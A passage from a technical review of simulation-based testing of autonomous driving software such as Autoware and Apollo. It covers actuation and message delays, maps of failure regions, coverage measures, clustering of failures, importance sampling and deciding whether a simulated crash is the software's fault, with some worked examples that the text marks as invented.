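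In *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, Festl and Stolz (2025) observed the same effect in simulation with three steering controllers, including pure pursuit and Stanley. At only 1 m/s, a total delay of 0.4 seconds made the car oscillate around the path with all three controllers, and it did not oscillate without the delay. Settings that brought the car back to its path faster also made the delay more harmful.

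Apollo shows similar behaviour in more realistic traffic. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts from simulations without failures. It uses the recorded speeds, positions and turning rates to find moments when another road user almost crossed the ego vehicle's path. It then cuts out a few seconds around each near miss, creates variants by replacing the nearest vehicle with another model or changing its steering angle, and runs them.

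Naziri and colleagues ran 144 test cases with Apollo 8 on two CARLA maps and found 30 failures. The car hit a fixed object such as a wall or a pole in 21 of these, had a side collision with another vehicle in four, and got stuck in five. They say that when another vehicle moves into Apollo's lane, the planner plans a sharper path around it. The control module follows this path with a wobble that looks like that of a badly tuned PID controller. The wobble can grow until the car drifts out of its lane and hits something that the perception module didn't reliably detect.

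The planner produced the sharp path and perception missed the pole, so this isn't purely a control-level failure. The comparison with a badly tuned PID controller is Naziri and colleagues' interpretation of the movements, and they don't report a measured gap between the planned and driven paths. Some of the triggers may be unrealistic, since the tool draws the other vehicle's steering angle from the simulator's full range. Still, the original runs had no failures, and small changes to a few seconds of them were enough to produce crashes.

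### Paths that arrive late or never

*Txt2Sce* also describes a case in which Autoware.ai's control modules never received a usable path. In scenarios with more road users, the software took longer to start up and sometimes published the destination after the control modules had started. The modules could not recover from a late path, so they waited indefinitely and the vehicle stood still even though a valid route existed.

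This fault depends on the order in which programs start, so it occurred only occasionally. It occurred more often in complicated scenarios than in the simple ones they were developed from. The researchers changed the launch files to force the correct order, which let their experiments run smoothly but removed the fault from later tests.

In current versions of Autoware, the controller discards input older than a set limit and sends a command only if it has recent results for both steering and speed, according to Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes*. This keeps the car from following an outdated path, but it also leaves the vehicle without new commands from the controller until fresh data arrive.

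Late paths also occur on real vehicles. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes road tests of DriveVA, a large neural network that plans a car's movements. The network computed its plans within the 1.2-second deadline, but half of the 622 plans reached the controller 1.50 seconds or more after the sensor data was captured. The extra time came from preparing the input and publishing the result, so a test that timed only the network would have missed the delay. At 10 m/s, a car travels 15 metres in 1.5 seconds.

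### Delay between command and response

Even a controller that receives its path on time has to wait for the vehicle to respond. *PID (Trajectory Follower)*, a copy of Autoware's design notes, puts the usual delay of accelerator and brake mechanisms at about 100 milliseconds. To compensate, the controller predicts the car's speed at the end of the delay and compares it with the target speed for that moment. Under braking at 6 m/s², the predicted speed is 0.6 m/s lower than the current speed.

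The prediction helps only if the assumed delay is roughly right. Festl and Stolz tested this at 11.1 m/s on a road with two bends, where the steering system and computing time together delayed the response by about 0.4 seconds. A compensator set to 0.4 seconds tracked the path far better than no compensator, and better than one set to 0.2 seconds.

*Drifting in the Future* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a car drifted around a circle with a 10-metre radius. The car stayed stable with prediction, but without it, delays in steering and engine power made the car slide further and further from side to side until it spun, both in simulation and in a real vehicle.

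Performance may drop suddenly once delay passes a threshold. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added delay to neural networks that drive a car. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the cars completed 92 to 100 per cent of their routes. At 200 milliseconds they completed at most 8 per cent, and collision rates were 83 to 100 per cent. The sharpest change came at about 150 milliseconds, so a replay with a 100-millisecond delay would have shown little sign of the problem.

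Other experiments found a more gradual decline. In *SWIFT* (2026), a neural network's driving score in CARLA fell from 75.6 with a 100-millisecond delay to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at one second. In that test, the network also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the scores combine two effects. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) separates them better for remote driving. With the same video delay, adding roughly 75 to 100 milliseconds to the command delay made lane keeping less stable and ended more runs early, based on 30 runs per condition.

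The delay can also arise outside the controller. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes testing an autonomous racing car's software with a simulator that can delay, distort or drop any message between two programs. In one scenario on the Las Vegas oval, the ego vehicle travels at 270 km/h and overtakes a car that starts 100 metres ahead at 220 km/h. As the overtaking begins, the simulator removes the satellite positioning and optical speed sensors and delays the remaining motion data.

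When the researchers delayed the lidar-based position estimate by 100 milliseconds, the car wobbled slightly, completed the manoeuvre and stopped safely. With a 500-millisecond delay, the localisation module lost the car's position, and the car hit its opponent and then left the track. At 270 km/h, a car covers 37.5 metres in 500 milliseconds.

This crash started in localisation, and the control module received a wrong position, so it isn't a control-level failure by the definition used here. The opponent was a "ghost" that could not react or be hit, so the researchers detected the collision afterwards from the logs. They describe one run at each delay and suggest raising the severity step by step to find the level at which the car crashes.

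Lambertini and colleagues also reproduced a real fault in simulation. During a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, their car lost its motion-sensor data for 400 milliseconds as it entered a corner, and the lidar-based position estimate drifted off the track. The software detected the error, ignored the lidar estimate and stopped the car. After replaying the fault, the researchers ran it again with one change, letting the car continue. Its estimated position stayed close to its true position for a while, until the uncertainty in the estimate crossed a safety limit and the car stopped. The replay confirmed what had happened, and the changed run indicated how much margin the software had.

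### Searching for control failures directly

Control-level failures are rare in ordinary scenario searches. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, ran two general search tools on Pylot in CARLA for six hours each. The tools found 363 collisions, but only five involved errors in the control module alone. The researchers could not attribute 237 of the collisions to any single module, usually because several had made errors.

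Wang and colleagues then built a search that targets one module at a time. They measure the control module's error by adding the difference between the ego vehicle's planned and actual position to the difference between its planned and actual velocity. A collision counts as control-caused if this sum exceeds 0.05 at some point in the half-second before the crash while the other modules stay within their own limits. The fitness function rewards scenarios in which the target module makes large errors, the other modules make small ones, and the ego vehicle comes close to hitting something.

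In three hours of testing for each of four traffic situations, the search found an average of 14.3 collisions caused by the control module. The best general tool found 7.0, and random sampling found 4.6. When the search targeted perception, planning or prediction, it found between 55 and 75 collisions. In one of the control-module collisions, the planner produced a safe path, but the control module reacted too slowly to follow it and the car hit another vehicle.

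These numbers depend on a strict limit. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 centimetres to Pylot's planned path in 100 runs that had previously gone well, and only about 3 per cent failed. A combined error of 0.05 will often be harmless, so finding one before a crash doesn't prove that it caused the crash.

Their check on the oracle has a similar weakness. They reran each control-caused collision with the control module's output replaced by immediate braking, and every collision disappeared. This shows that braking in time would have prevented these crashes, but braking would also have prevented many crashes caused by a bad plan. A more convincing test would make the car follow the planned path exactly and check whether it still crashes.

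Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the small number of control failures. Pylot's PID controller is robust with suitable gains, and scenario-based testing cannot directly create some of the conditions that upset such a controller, such as a sudden change in load. Their search changed the weather and the movements of other vehicles, but not the ego vehicle itself. To find control-level failures, testers should also vary the ego vehicle's mass, grip and brake delay.

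### An illustration: braking for a stopped car

The following example uses invented numbers to show how varying speed and distance can expose a failure that a replay misses. The ego vehicle approaches a stationary car. Its speed *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12 m/s, and the gap when it detects the car is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 to 20 metres. The vehicle takes *t* = 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate *a*, so it needs

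*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

metres to stop. The planner assumes that the brakes can achieve *a* = 6 m/s². The replay uses the middle of both ranges, 10 m/s and 17.5 metres.

On a dry road, the assumption is correct. In the replay, the vehicle needs 3 + 8.3 = 11.3 metres to stop, and it stops 6.2 metres short of the car. Only about 0.4 per cent of the variants collide, all with a speed above 11.7 m/s and a gap below 15.6 metres. In these variants the stopping distance exceeds the gap even by the planner's own figures, so the plan is unsafe and the failure isn't at the control level.

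On a wet road where the tyres limit braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle in the replay needs 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres to stop. It still stops with two metres to spare, but now about 33 per cent of the variants collide. In nearly all of these collisions, the planned trajectory would have stopped the vehicle in time, but the vehicle didn't follow it.

On a chart with speed on the horizontal axis and gap on the vertical axis, the wet-road failure boundary rises from the bottom edge at 9.8 m/s and 15 metres to the top edge at 11.5 m/s and 20 metres. It gets slightly steeper as it rises, passing through 15.5 metres at 10 m/s and 18.4 metres at 11 m/s. Every variant below and to the right of this curve ends in a collision. The replay is two metres above the curve and would have crashed at 10.7 m/s with the same gap. On the dry road, only variants in the bottom right-hand corner of the chart collide.

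The size of the region depends heavily on the assumed friction. A deceleration of 4 m/s² corresponds to a friction coefficient of about 0.41, which is within the range that *Txt2Sce* uses for rain but means a very slippery road. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, assigns a coefficient of 0.86 to asphalt with half a millimetre of water. On that road, the car could brake at the planned 6 m/s² and the failure rate would stay at 0.4 per cent.

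A delay of 0.3 seconds may be optimistic for Autoware. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports an average of 522 milliseconds between perception and decision on a vehicle that runs it, with 369 milliseconds spent passing messages between programs. A faster messaging method cut the average to 290 milliseconds. The table shows how the example changes with the longer delay:

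| Braking | Delay before braking | Replay at 10 m/s and 17.5 m | Variants that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.3 s | Stops 6.2 m short | 0.4% |
| 6 m/s² | 0.52 s | Stops 3.9 m short | 11% |
| 4 m/s² | 0.3 s | Stops 2.0 m short | 33% |
| 4 m/s² | 0.52 s | Hits the car at about 1.3 m/s | 52% |

The replay finally crashes in the last row, at about 5 km/h. A tester who saw only this replay would know that the software can fail, but not that about half of the similar situations also end in a crash, some at much higher speeds.

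Better control would not prevent the wet-road collisions in this example, because the brakes already use all the available grip. The software could avoid them by steering around the car or by approaching more slowly on a wet road. The planner makes both decisions, even though the oracle would classify the failure as control-level.

### What each kind of replay can show

Suppose the tester replays recorded messages to the planner for the wet-road example. The planner receives the stopped car's position and the ego vehicle's speed, and plans to stop in 11.3 metres. The test passes because this is well within the 17.5-metre gap. No vehicle carries out the plan, so the road's grip never affects the result. The test would also pass with 99.6 per cent of the variants.

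Adding the control module to this test doesn't help, because the recorded speed can't respond to its commands. One second after braking begins, the plan calls for 4 m/s. If the car in the recording kept going at 10 m/s, the controller's speed error is −6 m/s, and it brakes harder and harder. In a real vehicle, braking would reduce the speed, so the controller wouldn't issue such extreme commands.

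A closed-loop replay with the real control module can reveal a control-level failure, but only if the one set of conditions it tests lies in the failure region. In the example, replaying a crash at 11.5 m/s with a gap of 16 metres on the wet road would reveal the failure, because the car needs 20 metres to stop. If the crash report didn't mention the rain and the tester used a dry road, the car would need only 14.5 metres and the replay would pass.

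Running the replay many times varies the timing but not the speed, gap or grip. On the wet road, the replay at 10 m/s with a 17.5-metre gap crashes only if the delay exceeds 0.5 seconds. If the software normally takes 0.3 seconds and occasionally 0.6, repeated runs will eventually produce a crash. On the dry road, the delay would have to exceed 0.9 seconds.

Replaying only an unusually severe case can also miss failures, because a harder situation doesn't always produce a worse result. Xiao and colleagues tested braking on roads that were more slippery on one side than the other, with five levels of difference between the sides. On the road with an average friction coefficient of 0.6, a car steered by pure pursuit passed at the smallest difference, failed at the next three and passed again at the largest. A tester who tried only the most uneven road would have missed all three failures.

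A simulator can also miss control-level failures, however many variants the tester runs, if the simulated vehicle can't fail the way a real one does. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) compares simulation with tests on a physical vehicle that steers like a car. The choice of planner barely affected the smoothness of steering commands in simulation but made a substantial difference on the real vehicle. The simulated vehicle followed speed commands almost perfectly, which hid the speed differences that occurred on the real one.

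## What part of the failure surface does a test campaign cover?

Testing two thousand variants of one crash can map the failures near that crash in detail, but not failures on other roads, with other road users, or at values the tester kept constant. Researchers who mapped failures over a grid of situations found narrow bands and scattered patches as well as large blocks, so testing one point reveals little even about its neighbours. No single number measures how much of the failure surface a campaign has covered, because nobody knows how large that surface is.

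### Regions, boundaries and rates

Suppose first that the software is deterministic, so each variant *x* always has the same outcome. The failure region is the set of points in the parameter space *X* where the software fails, and the failure surface is the boundary of that region. In the wet-road braking example, the surface is the curve that separates the combinations of speed and gap at which the vehicle stops from those at which it crashes.

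If outcomes vary from run to run, each point has a failure probability *p*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the failure region is the set of points where *p*(*x*) exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the delay in the braking example is 0.3 seconds in nine runs out of ten and 0.6 seconds in the tenth. At 10 m/s, the vehicle always crashes with a gap below 15.5 metres and never crashes with a gap above 18.5 metres. In between, it crashes in one run out of ten. Those points belong to the failure region if the threshold is 5 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent.

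The overall failure rate is the average of *p*(*x*) over the variants that the tester draws:

*P* = ∫ *p*(*x*) · *q*(*x*) d*x*

Here *q*(*x*) is the distribution of the variants. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses this average as a measure of safety, with *q* describing the scenarios that the vehicle would meet in service. A tester who uses a different *q* gets a different rate from the same software. In this invented example, the ego vehicle can approach a hazard at one of three speeds:

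| Speed | Chance of failure, *p* | Share of runs, as in traffic | Share of runs, all speeds equal | Share of runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0% | 90% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 10 m/s | 2% | 9% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 12 m/s | 50% | 1% | 33.3% | 80% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.68%** | **17.3%** | **40.2%** |

The last column has a failure rate 59 times that of the first, although the software is the same in both.

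Measured failure rates differ even more between scenarios. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes four intersection scenarios (South, North, West and East) that use the same ranges of vehicle starting speeds and distances. The researchers ran each scenario on a computer cluster until it had produced more than 1,000 failures, which took three weeks in total. The system failed in about one in 690,000 runs of the South scenario and about one in 1,300 runs of the North. In a campaign that ran the four scenarios equally often, the North scenario would account for 87 per cent of failures. The same system would appear about 500 times safer in a campaign that tested only the South scenario than in one that tested only the North.

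A failure rate for variants of a crash means little without the distribution of those variants. Safa and colleagues used a default range of 8 to 12 m/s for the Chevrolet crash, so even a precise failure rate over that range would not show how often Autoware would fail when oncoming cars drift over the line on real roads.

### Two meanings of "expanding the failure surface"

Testing "expands the failure surface" only in the sense that a tester sees more of it; the surface itself does not grow. If a tester widens the speed range from 8–12 to 8–20 m/s, the software gains no new faults, and the additional runs show how it already behaved at speeds such as 15 m/s.

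The failure surface changes when the software changes, and a fix can break something that used to work. The statistical model in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* simplifies this by assuming that each fix removes one failure region and creates no others.

The test set-up can change the surface too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Apollo 8.0, an early version of the current Autoware, and the built-in driving software of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. To make results repeatable, they forced Autoware's modules to run in a strict order, switched off one of Apollo's options for running tasks in parallel, and fixed the random settings of the other two. They note that the ordered version of Autoware shows only one of its possible behaviours. Their maps therefore show a sharp boundary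 between passing and failing, where the normal software would have points that fail only some of the time.

### Maps of four driving systems

Li and colleagues tested merging, changing lanes, and crossing a junction with a yield sign or a traffic light. In the merging tests, the ego vehicle approaches a main road from a side road with a yield sign. A second car approaches on the main road, and a third is on that road beyond the merge. The ego vehicle starts just far enough away to stop before the main road, so waiting is always a safe choice.

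For each starting speed, they varied the distances of the approaching car and the car ahead from 0 to 320 metres. They started with steps of 40 metres, then used finer steps wherever the ego vehicle switched from waiting to going. Every test received one of these verdicts:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CS | The ego vehicle waits safely ("safe caution") |
| PS | The ego vehicle goes ahead safely ("safe progress") |
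| CU, PU | It waits or goes ahead, but breaks a safety rule |
| Ae | It hits the approaching car |
| Aa | The approaching car hits it |
| Fsw | The driving software fails |
| Blk | It gets stuck partway and blocks the approaching car |

Here is part of the grid for Autoware merging from 10 m/s:

| Distance of the approaching car | Car ahead at 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 60 m | 80 m | 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
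| 80 m | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS |
| 85 m | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS | CS |
| 90 m | CS | Aa | Aa | Aa | Aa | Aa |
| 95 m | CS | PS | Aa | Aa | Aa | PS |
| 100 m | CS | PS | Aa | Aa | PS | PS |
| 105 m | CS | PS | PS | PS | PS | PS |
| 120 m | CS | PS | PS | PS | PS | PS |

Autoware waits when the approaching car is close and merges safely when it is far away. The collisions occur in a narrow band of distances in between. Li and colleagues first tested in 40-metre steps, which included 80 and 120 metres, and found no collision at either distance. They found the band by using finer steps around the distance where Autoware's decision changes.

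The band depends on the starting speed. From a standstill, the collisions occur with the approaching car 205 to 215 metres away. From 5 m/s, no test ended in a collision. From 15 m/s, the band is wider but includes some safe combinations of distances. When the approaching car is 120 metres away, for instance, Autoware merges safely if the car ahead is 15 to 45 metres away, but there is a collision if the car ahead is 10 metres away or at least 50.

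A connected block of failures can also have more than one cause. In the collisions from 10 m/s with the car ahead 10 to 60 metres away, Autoware stops at the merging point and the other car has no room to brake. When the car ahead is at least 65 metres away, Autoware slows down without stopping, and the other car hits it from behind.

Apollo's failure regions have other shapes. Its eight merging collisions all happened from a standstill with the approaching car 90 metres away. It waited safely at 85 metres and merged safely at 95. In lane changes from 5 m/s, its software failed over a large area with a thin strip of safe lane changes through the middle. When the approaching car was at least 160 metres away, the software failed with the car ahead at 30 or 40 metres but worked with it at 35. All 15 of Apollo's lane-change collisions happened at one speed and one distance of the approaching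 car.

The yield-sign crossing shows how much the failure region depends on the oracle:

| Driving software | Tests | Collisions | Rule violations without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 903 | 0 | 500 |
| Autoware | 849 | 8 | 321 |
| CARLA's software | 910 | 84 | 348 |
| LGSVL's software | 960 | 129 | 429 |

The safety rules forbid the ego vehicle from stopping in the area where the two paths cross, and forbid both cars from being there at once. Apollo has no failure region on this grid if only collisions count as failures, but more than half of the grid is a failure region if violations of the safety rules count too. Autoware's eight collisions are scattered, with two in isolated cells at 10 m/s and six in two short rows at 15 m/s.

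Even a single cell may belong to a narrow band that passes between the tested points. The grids also have only two distances and a few speeds, so a patch that looks isolated may connect to others along a dimension that Li and colleagues did not vary.

Across all four systems and all four situations, 3,962 of 14,506 tests (27.31 per cent) revealed a defect. This percentage doesn't measure the share of situations that fail, because Li and colleagues placed many more tests where the verdict changes. In the Autoware grid above, the full column for a car ahead at 120 metres has 16 tests, and two of them (12.5 per cent) end in a collision. Those two collisions fall in a band that covers less than 10 of the 320 metres, or about 3 per cent.

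### What one point reveals about its neighbours

Suppose a crash report puts the approaching car 110 metres away and the car ahead at 120 metres, with the ego vehicle at 10 m/s, and a replay passes. If the tester varies the 110 metres by 10 per cent either way (99 to 121 metres), every grid point in the range also passes. Varying it by 20 per cent (88 to 132 metres) brings in the collisions at 90 and 91.6 metres. If these belong to one band of failures, the band takes up 1.6 to 7 metres of the 44-metre range, so 4 to 16 per cent of random variants would fail. A hundred variants would then have at least a 97 per cent chance of including a failure. Whether variation finds this fault therefore depends on the width of the range.

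A failing replay is also hard to interpret, because only tests of nearby points can show whether the failure is isolated or part of a larger block. A replay of one of Autoware's isolated yield-sign collisions fails, and so does a replay from the middle of Apollo's block of software failures. The first failure disappears if one distance changes by five metres, while the second persists across more than 100 metres.

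Testing only the hardest case can't replace these tests, as the braking results on uneven roads showed. Li and colleagues call driving software rational if, whenever it passes a case, it also passes all the easier ones, and some of the software they tested was not. When Apollo merges from 15 m/s, it goes ahead in most tests with the approaching car 65 to 80 metres away, waits at 90 to 150 metres, and goes ahead again from 160 metres. At the shorter distances, the other car stops and lets Apollo in. At the middle distances, the other car has time to move sideways within its lane and passes first. Li and colleagues write that such anomalies make it extremely difficult to find defects systematically.

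### Measures of coverage

Li and colleagues propose judging any coverage measure by whether two sets of tests with the same coverage give roughly the same results. Common measures often fail this check.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of grid cells that the campaign has tested. With ten values for each of four parameters, the grid has 10,000 cells, and 2,000 random variants would reach about 18 per cent of them. A fifth parameter with ten values would cut that to 2 per cent. This measure also counts a cell as covered whatever happens there, so a campaign could cover every cell of a lane-change grid without testing how the software changes lanes. Autoware, for example, passed all 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. Li and colleagues traced this to its formula for a safe gap, which required the approaching car to be about 313 metres away even if the ego vehicle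 slowed to a stop.

Parameter coverage measures only whether the tests have used each value of each parameter at least once. In the example with four parameters, ten runs can achieve full parameter coverage while reaching only 0.1 per cent of the grid. A stricter version requires every pair of values from different parameters to appear together, which takes at least 100 runs. Neither guarantees finding a failure that needs a particular combination of three values, such as Autoware's merging collisions, which depend on the speed and both distances.

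Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, measure coverage on a flat map of test scenarios. They describe each scenario by features such as the weather, the number of pedestrians and the distance to the nearest obstacle, with 61 features in one set of tests. Their method selects the features that best separate safe from unsafe scenarios and projects the scenarios onto the map, with safe ones towards one side and unsafe ones towards the other. It uses the lowest and highest value of each feature to draw a boundary around every scenario that could exist. Coverage is the share of the area inside the boundary that the tests fill, and the empty areas show where to add tests.

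The map shows gaps that a count of runs doesn't, but only in the features the testers recorded. If nobody recorded road friction, tests on dry roads alone could fill the whole map.

Neelofar and Aleti reject code coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program its tests have run. They argue that an automated vehicle's behavior depends on its training data as well as its source code. This applies strongly to a neural network that steers directly from camera images, but less to Autoware's rule-based planning and control, where measuring code coverage would at least show which branches no test had run.

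Another option is to compare the failures one method found with all the failures that several methods found, as Zhou did for Apollo. This comparison cannot include failures that every method missed.

### Many failures, few patterns

A campaign can also count different kinds of failure, which requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) develops one for a simulated two-lane motorway with two cars. A neural network controls the ego vehicle, and the testing tool controls the other car. The tool first learns manoeuvres that lead to collisions, then replays them from different starting positions and speeds chosen by a genetic algorithm. It counts only collisions in which the other car had left the ego vehicle a safe distance.

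The tool removes near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds during the last eight steps before the crash. It then turns each remaining failure into a list of event codes, one per time step. A 0 means nothing notable happened, a 6 means the other car cut in ahead, a 7 means it slowed down in the same lane, and 999 means the cars collided. The list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 describes a cut-in followed by braking and a crash.

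The difference between two lists is the number of entries the tool must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If the cut-in and everything after it happen one step earlier, the tool deletes a single 0, so the difference is 1. The tool links each failure to the ones most like it, then divides the resulting network into groups with a standard community-detection algorithm.

The grouping reduced about 200 different failures to about 12 patterns for each of the two controllers that Humeniuk and colleagues tested. They watched recordings from the groups and found that in most patterns the ego vehicle either changed lanes without enough room or failed to slow down for the car ahead. Reporting 200 failures would therefore greatly overstate how many different problems the controller had.

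The 12 groups describe how the cars moved, and one weakness in the controller can produce several patterns of movement, so 12 is not a count of faults. The method can also treat different situations as similar. If the 6 in the list above becomes a 0, the other car never cuts in, but the difference is only 1, the same as for an identical crash one step earlier. The number of groups depends on settings that Humeniuk and colleagues tuned on about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand.

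They also compared the genetic algorithm with a version that used random starting conditions instead. The guided version found 31 per cent more failures on one of the controllers but only about 10 per cent more failure patterns on average, and the second difference was not statistically significant. Guidance may therefore have led mostly to more examples of the same patterns, although a motorway with two cars may not have many patterns to find.

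The choice of search method can matter for the same reason. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two methods that test a commercial truck's planner by adding errors to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. Both concentrate on the failure region and favour errors that are likely to occur. According to the paper, the choice of method may affect which kinds of failure a tester finds, so running two different methods for half the time each may reveal more kinds than running one for the full time.

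### What variation around one crash leaves out

Safa and colleagues generated their 2,000 variants "while preserving the core crash geometry", so the variants of the Chevrolet crash all have two cars on a straight two-lane road, with one car crossing the centre line. None has a junction, a bend, a third car or a pedestrian.

These omissions matter because failure rates differ so much between situations. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Autoware collided in 18 per cent of merging tests, 1 per cent of yield-sign crossing tests and no lane-change tests. The collision rate in *Txt2Sce* also depended on the number of other road users.

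Whether a campaign around one crash can find a particular fault depends on where the failure region lies. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* contrasts a region that spreads across many logical scenarios, such as a perception error that can occur almost anywhere, with one that lies inside a single logical scenario. Suppose that a tester has 100 runs and ten equally common logical scenarios. In one case, a fault causes a failure in 1 per cent of runs in every scenario. In the other, it causes a failure in 10 per cent of runs in one scenario and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 1 per cent in both cases, but the chance of finding the fault differs:

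| Use of 100 runs | Fault spread over all ten scenarios | Fault in one unknown scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All in one scenario | 63% | 10% |
| Ten in each scenario | 63% | 65% |

Testing only variants of one crash has no disadvantage when the fault appears in every situation, but it usually misses a fault that appears only in a different situation. A tester doesn't know in advance which kind of fault the software has, which is a reason to test variants of many crashes.

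Some omissions are harder to notice because they concern what happened before the scenario starts. Li and colleagues found that Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and that it covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 m/s. But if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres, because its braking builds up over time. A reconstruction that begins at 15 m/s with a 25-metre gap would therefore end in a collision, while a car already braking at that speed and distance would stop in time. A tester who varies only speed and gap would not see why the outcomes differ.

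### Testing in varied traffic

Another approach starts with ordinary traffic instead of a crash and measures the software's crash rate per mile. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied one such test, the Driving Intelligence Test, to Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They simulated Mcity, a Michigan test site with a main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, each ending when it crashed or completed the route. The other vehicles' starting positions and behaviour varied between laps.

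Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, so simulating a good driver in ordinary traffic would produce very few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent in the test. To correct for this, the method weights each crash by *q*(*x*), the situation's probability in ordinary traffic, divided by the probability with which the test chose that situation.

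In the example with three speeds, the guided search chose 12 m/s in 80 per cent of runs instead of 1 per cent, so each failure at that speed counts as 1/80. Each failure at 10 m/s counts as 0.9. In 1,000 runs, the search would produce about 400 failures at 12 m/s and two at 10 m/s. These count as 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 failures, which gives the failure rate in traffic, 0.68 per cent. This correction works only if the tester knows the probability of each choice and every situation in which the software might fail has some chance of being chosen. A genetic algorithm normally doesn't provide such probabilities, so it is hard to estimate a crash rate from its results.

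Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 0.00301 times per mile, or about once every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. To check the simulated traffic, they measured the crash rate of the simulated human drivers, which was 2.93 per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00.

A campaign based on one crash cannot produce such a rate because it leaves out how often the situation occurs. The same study illustrates this with a second test of Autoware in 14 standard situations, including one in which an oncoming vehicle enters the ego vehicle's lane, as in the Chevrolet crash. Liu and colleagues ran 51 versions of that situation three times each, excluding versions that no human driver could have handled, and Autoware collided in 71 per cent of the runs. If an oncoming car crossed the line once in ten million miles (an invented figure), failures of this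 kind would add 0.7 crashes over that distance, compared with Autoware's estimated total of about 30,000. Repairing its response to oncoming cars would be worthwhile but would hardly change the crash rate.

The laps in varied traffic also exposed faults that testers would be unlikely to anticipate from a crash database. In a small roundabout, another vehicle edged into Autoware's path, Autoware planned a way around it, and the new plan triggered an error that left the ego vehicle stuck. This happened only at particular relative positions of the two vehicles, so a tester who ran a few merging scenarios would probably have missed it. At a junction, Autoware stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because Autoware's prediction module ignored traffic lights. Neither event was a collision. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and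 colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, cites research in which more than 90 per cent of crashes of automated vehicles involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. Reports of human crashes may therefore be a poor guide to where driving software fails.

The test in varied traffic also has large gaps. It covers only one site, with a 30 mph (48 km/h) speed limit, in daylight and dry weather, so it would not have found the wheel slip on wet roads that *Txt2Sce* describes. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, which excludes perception errors. Their repeat of the test with a real car on the track used a separate control method to carry out Autoware's plans, so it could not reveal failures in Autoware's controller.

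A campaign in varied traffic also runs any one situation only a few times, so it is poor at measuring the extent of a fault. The two kinds of test can work together, as in the case of the roundabout error that Liu and colleagues reported and Autoware's developers fixed. Before accepting such a fix, a tester could turn the positions of the two vehicles into a logical scenario and run several hundred variants around them to find out how large the failure region was and whether the new version has removed all of it.

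## When is a failure found in simulation a fault of the driving software?

A failure in simulation counts against the driving software only if four things hold. A capable driver could have avoided it, the situation could plausibly occur, the simulator calculated the events correctly, and the link between simulator and software passed on every message and command correctly. The main objection to counting failures from varied scenarios is that many of them do not meet these conditions. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues collected cases in which researchers had gone back through simulated accidents and worked out who caused them:

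| Source of the scenarios | Accidents | Attributed to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with random starting points and constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-FUZZER | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz, a similar search tool | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24%) |

A tester can therefore raise the number of "failures" simply by making the other cars drive worse.

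### Collisions that no driver could avoid

According to the crash report that Safa and colleagues reproduce for case 128697, the Volkswagen's driver could not avoid the Chevrolet. If Autoware drives the Volkswagen and crashes too, it may have done no worse than a person. Testers need a rule for separating such collisions from avoidable ones.

Some testers exclude whole categories of crash. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) instructs its language model not to write scenarios in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind or the two collide head-on. This rule is easy to apply, but it would reject every variant of the Chevrolet crash, including those in which the software had time to move aside.

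A formula can judge each collision separately. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) presents a tool in which language models write scenarios intended to cause collisions. Its developers label a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of space to the side, or more space ahead than

*d* = *v*² / (2 · 6.5) + 1.5

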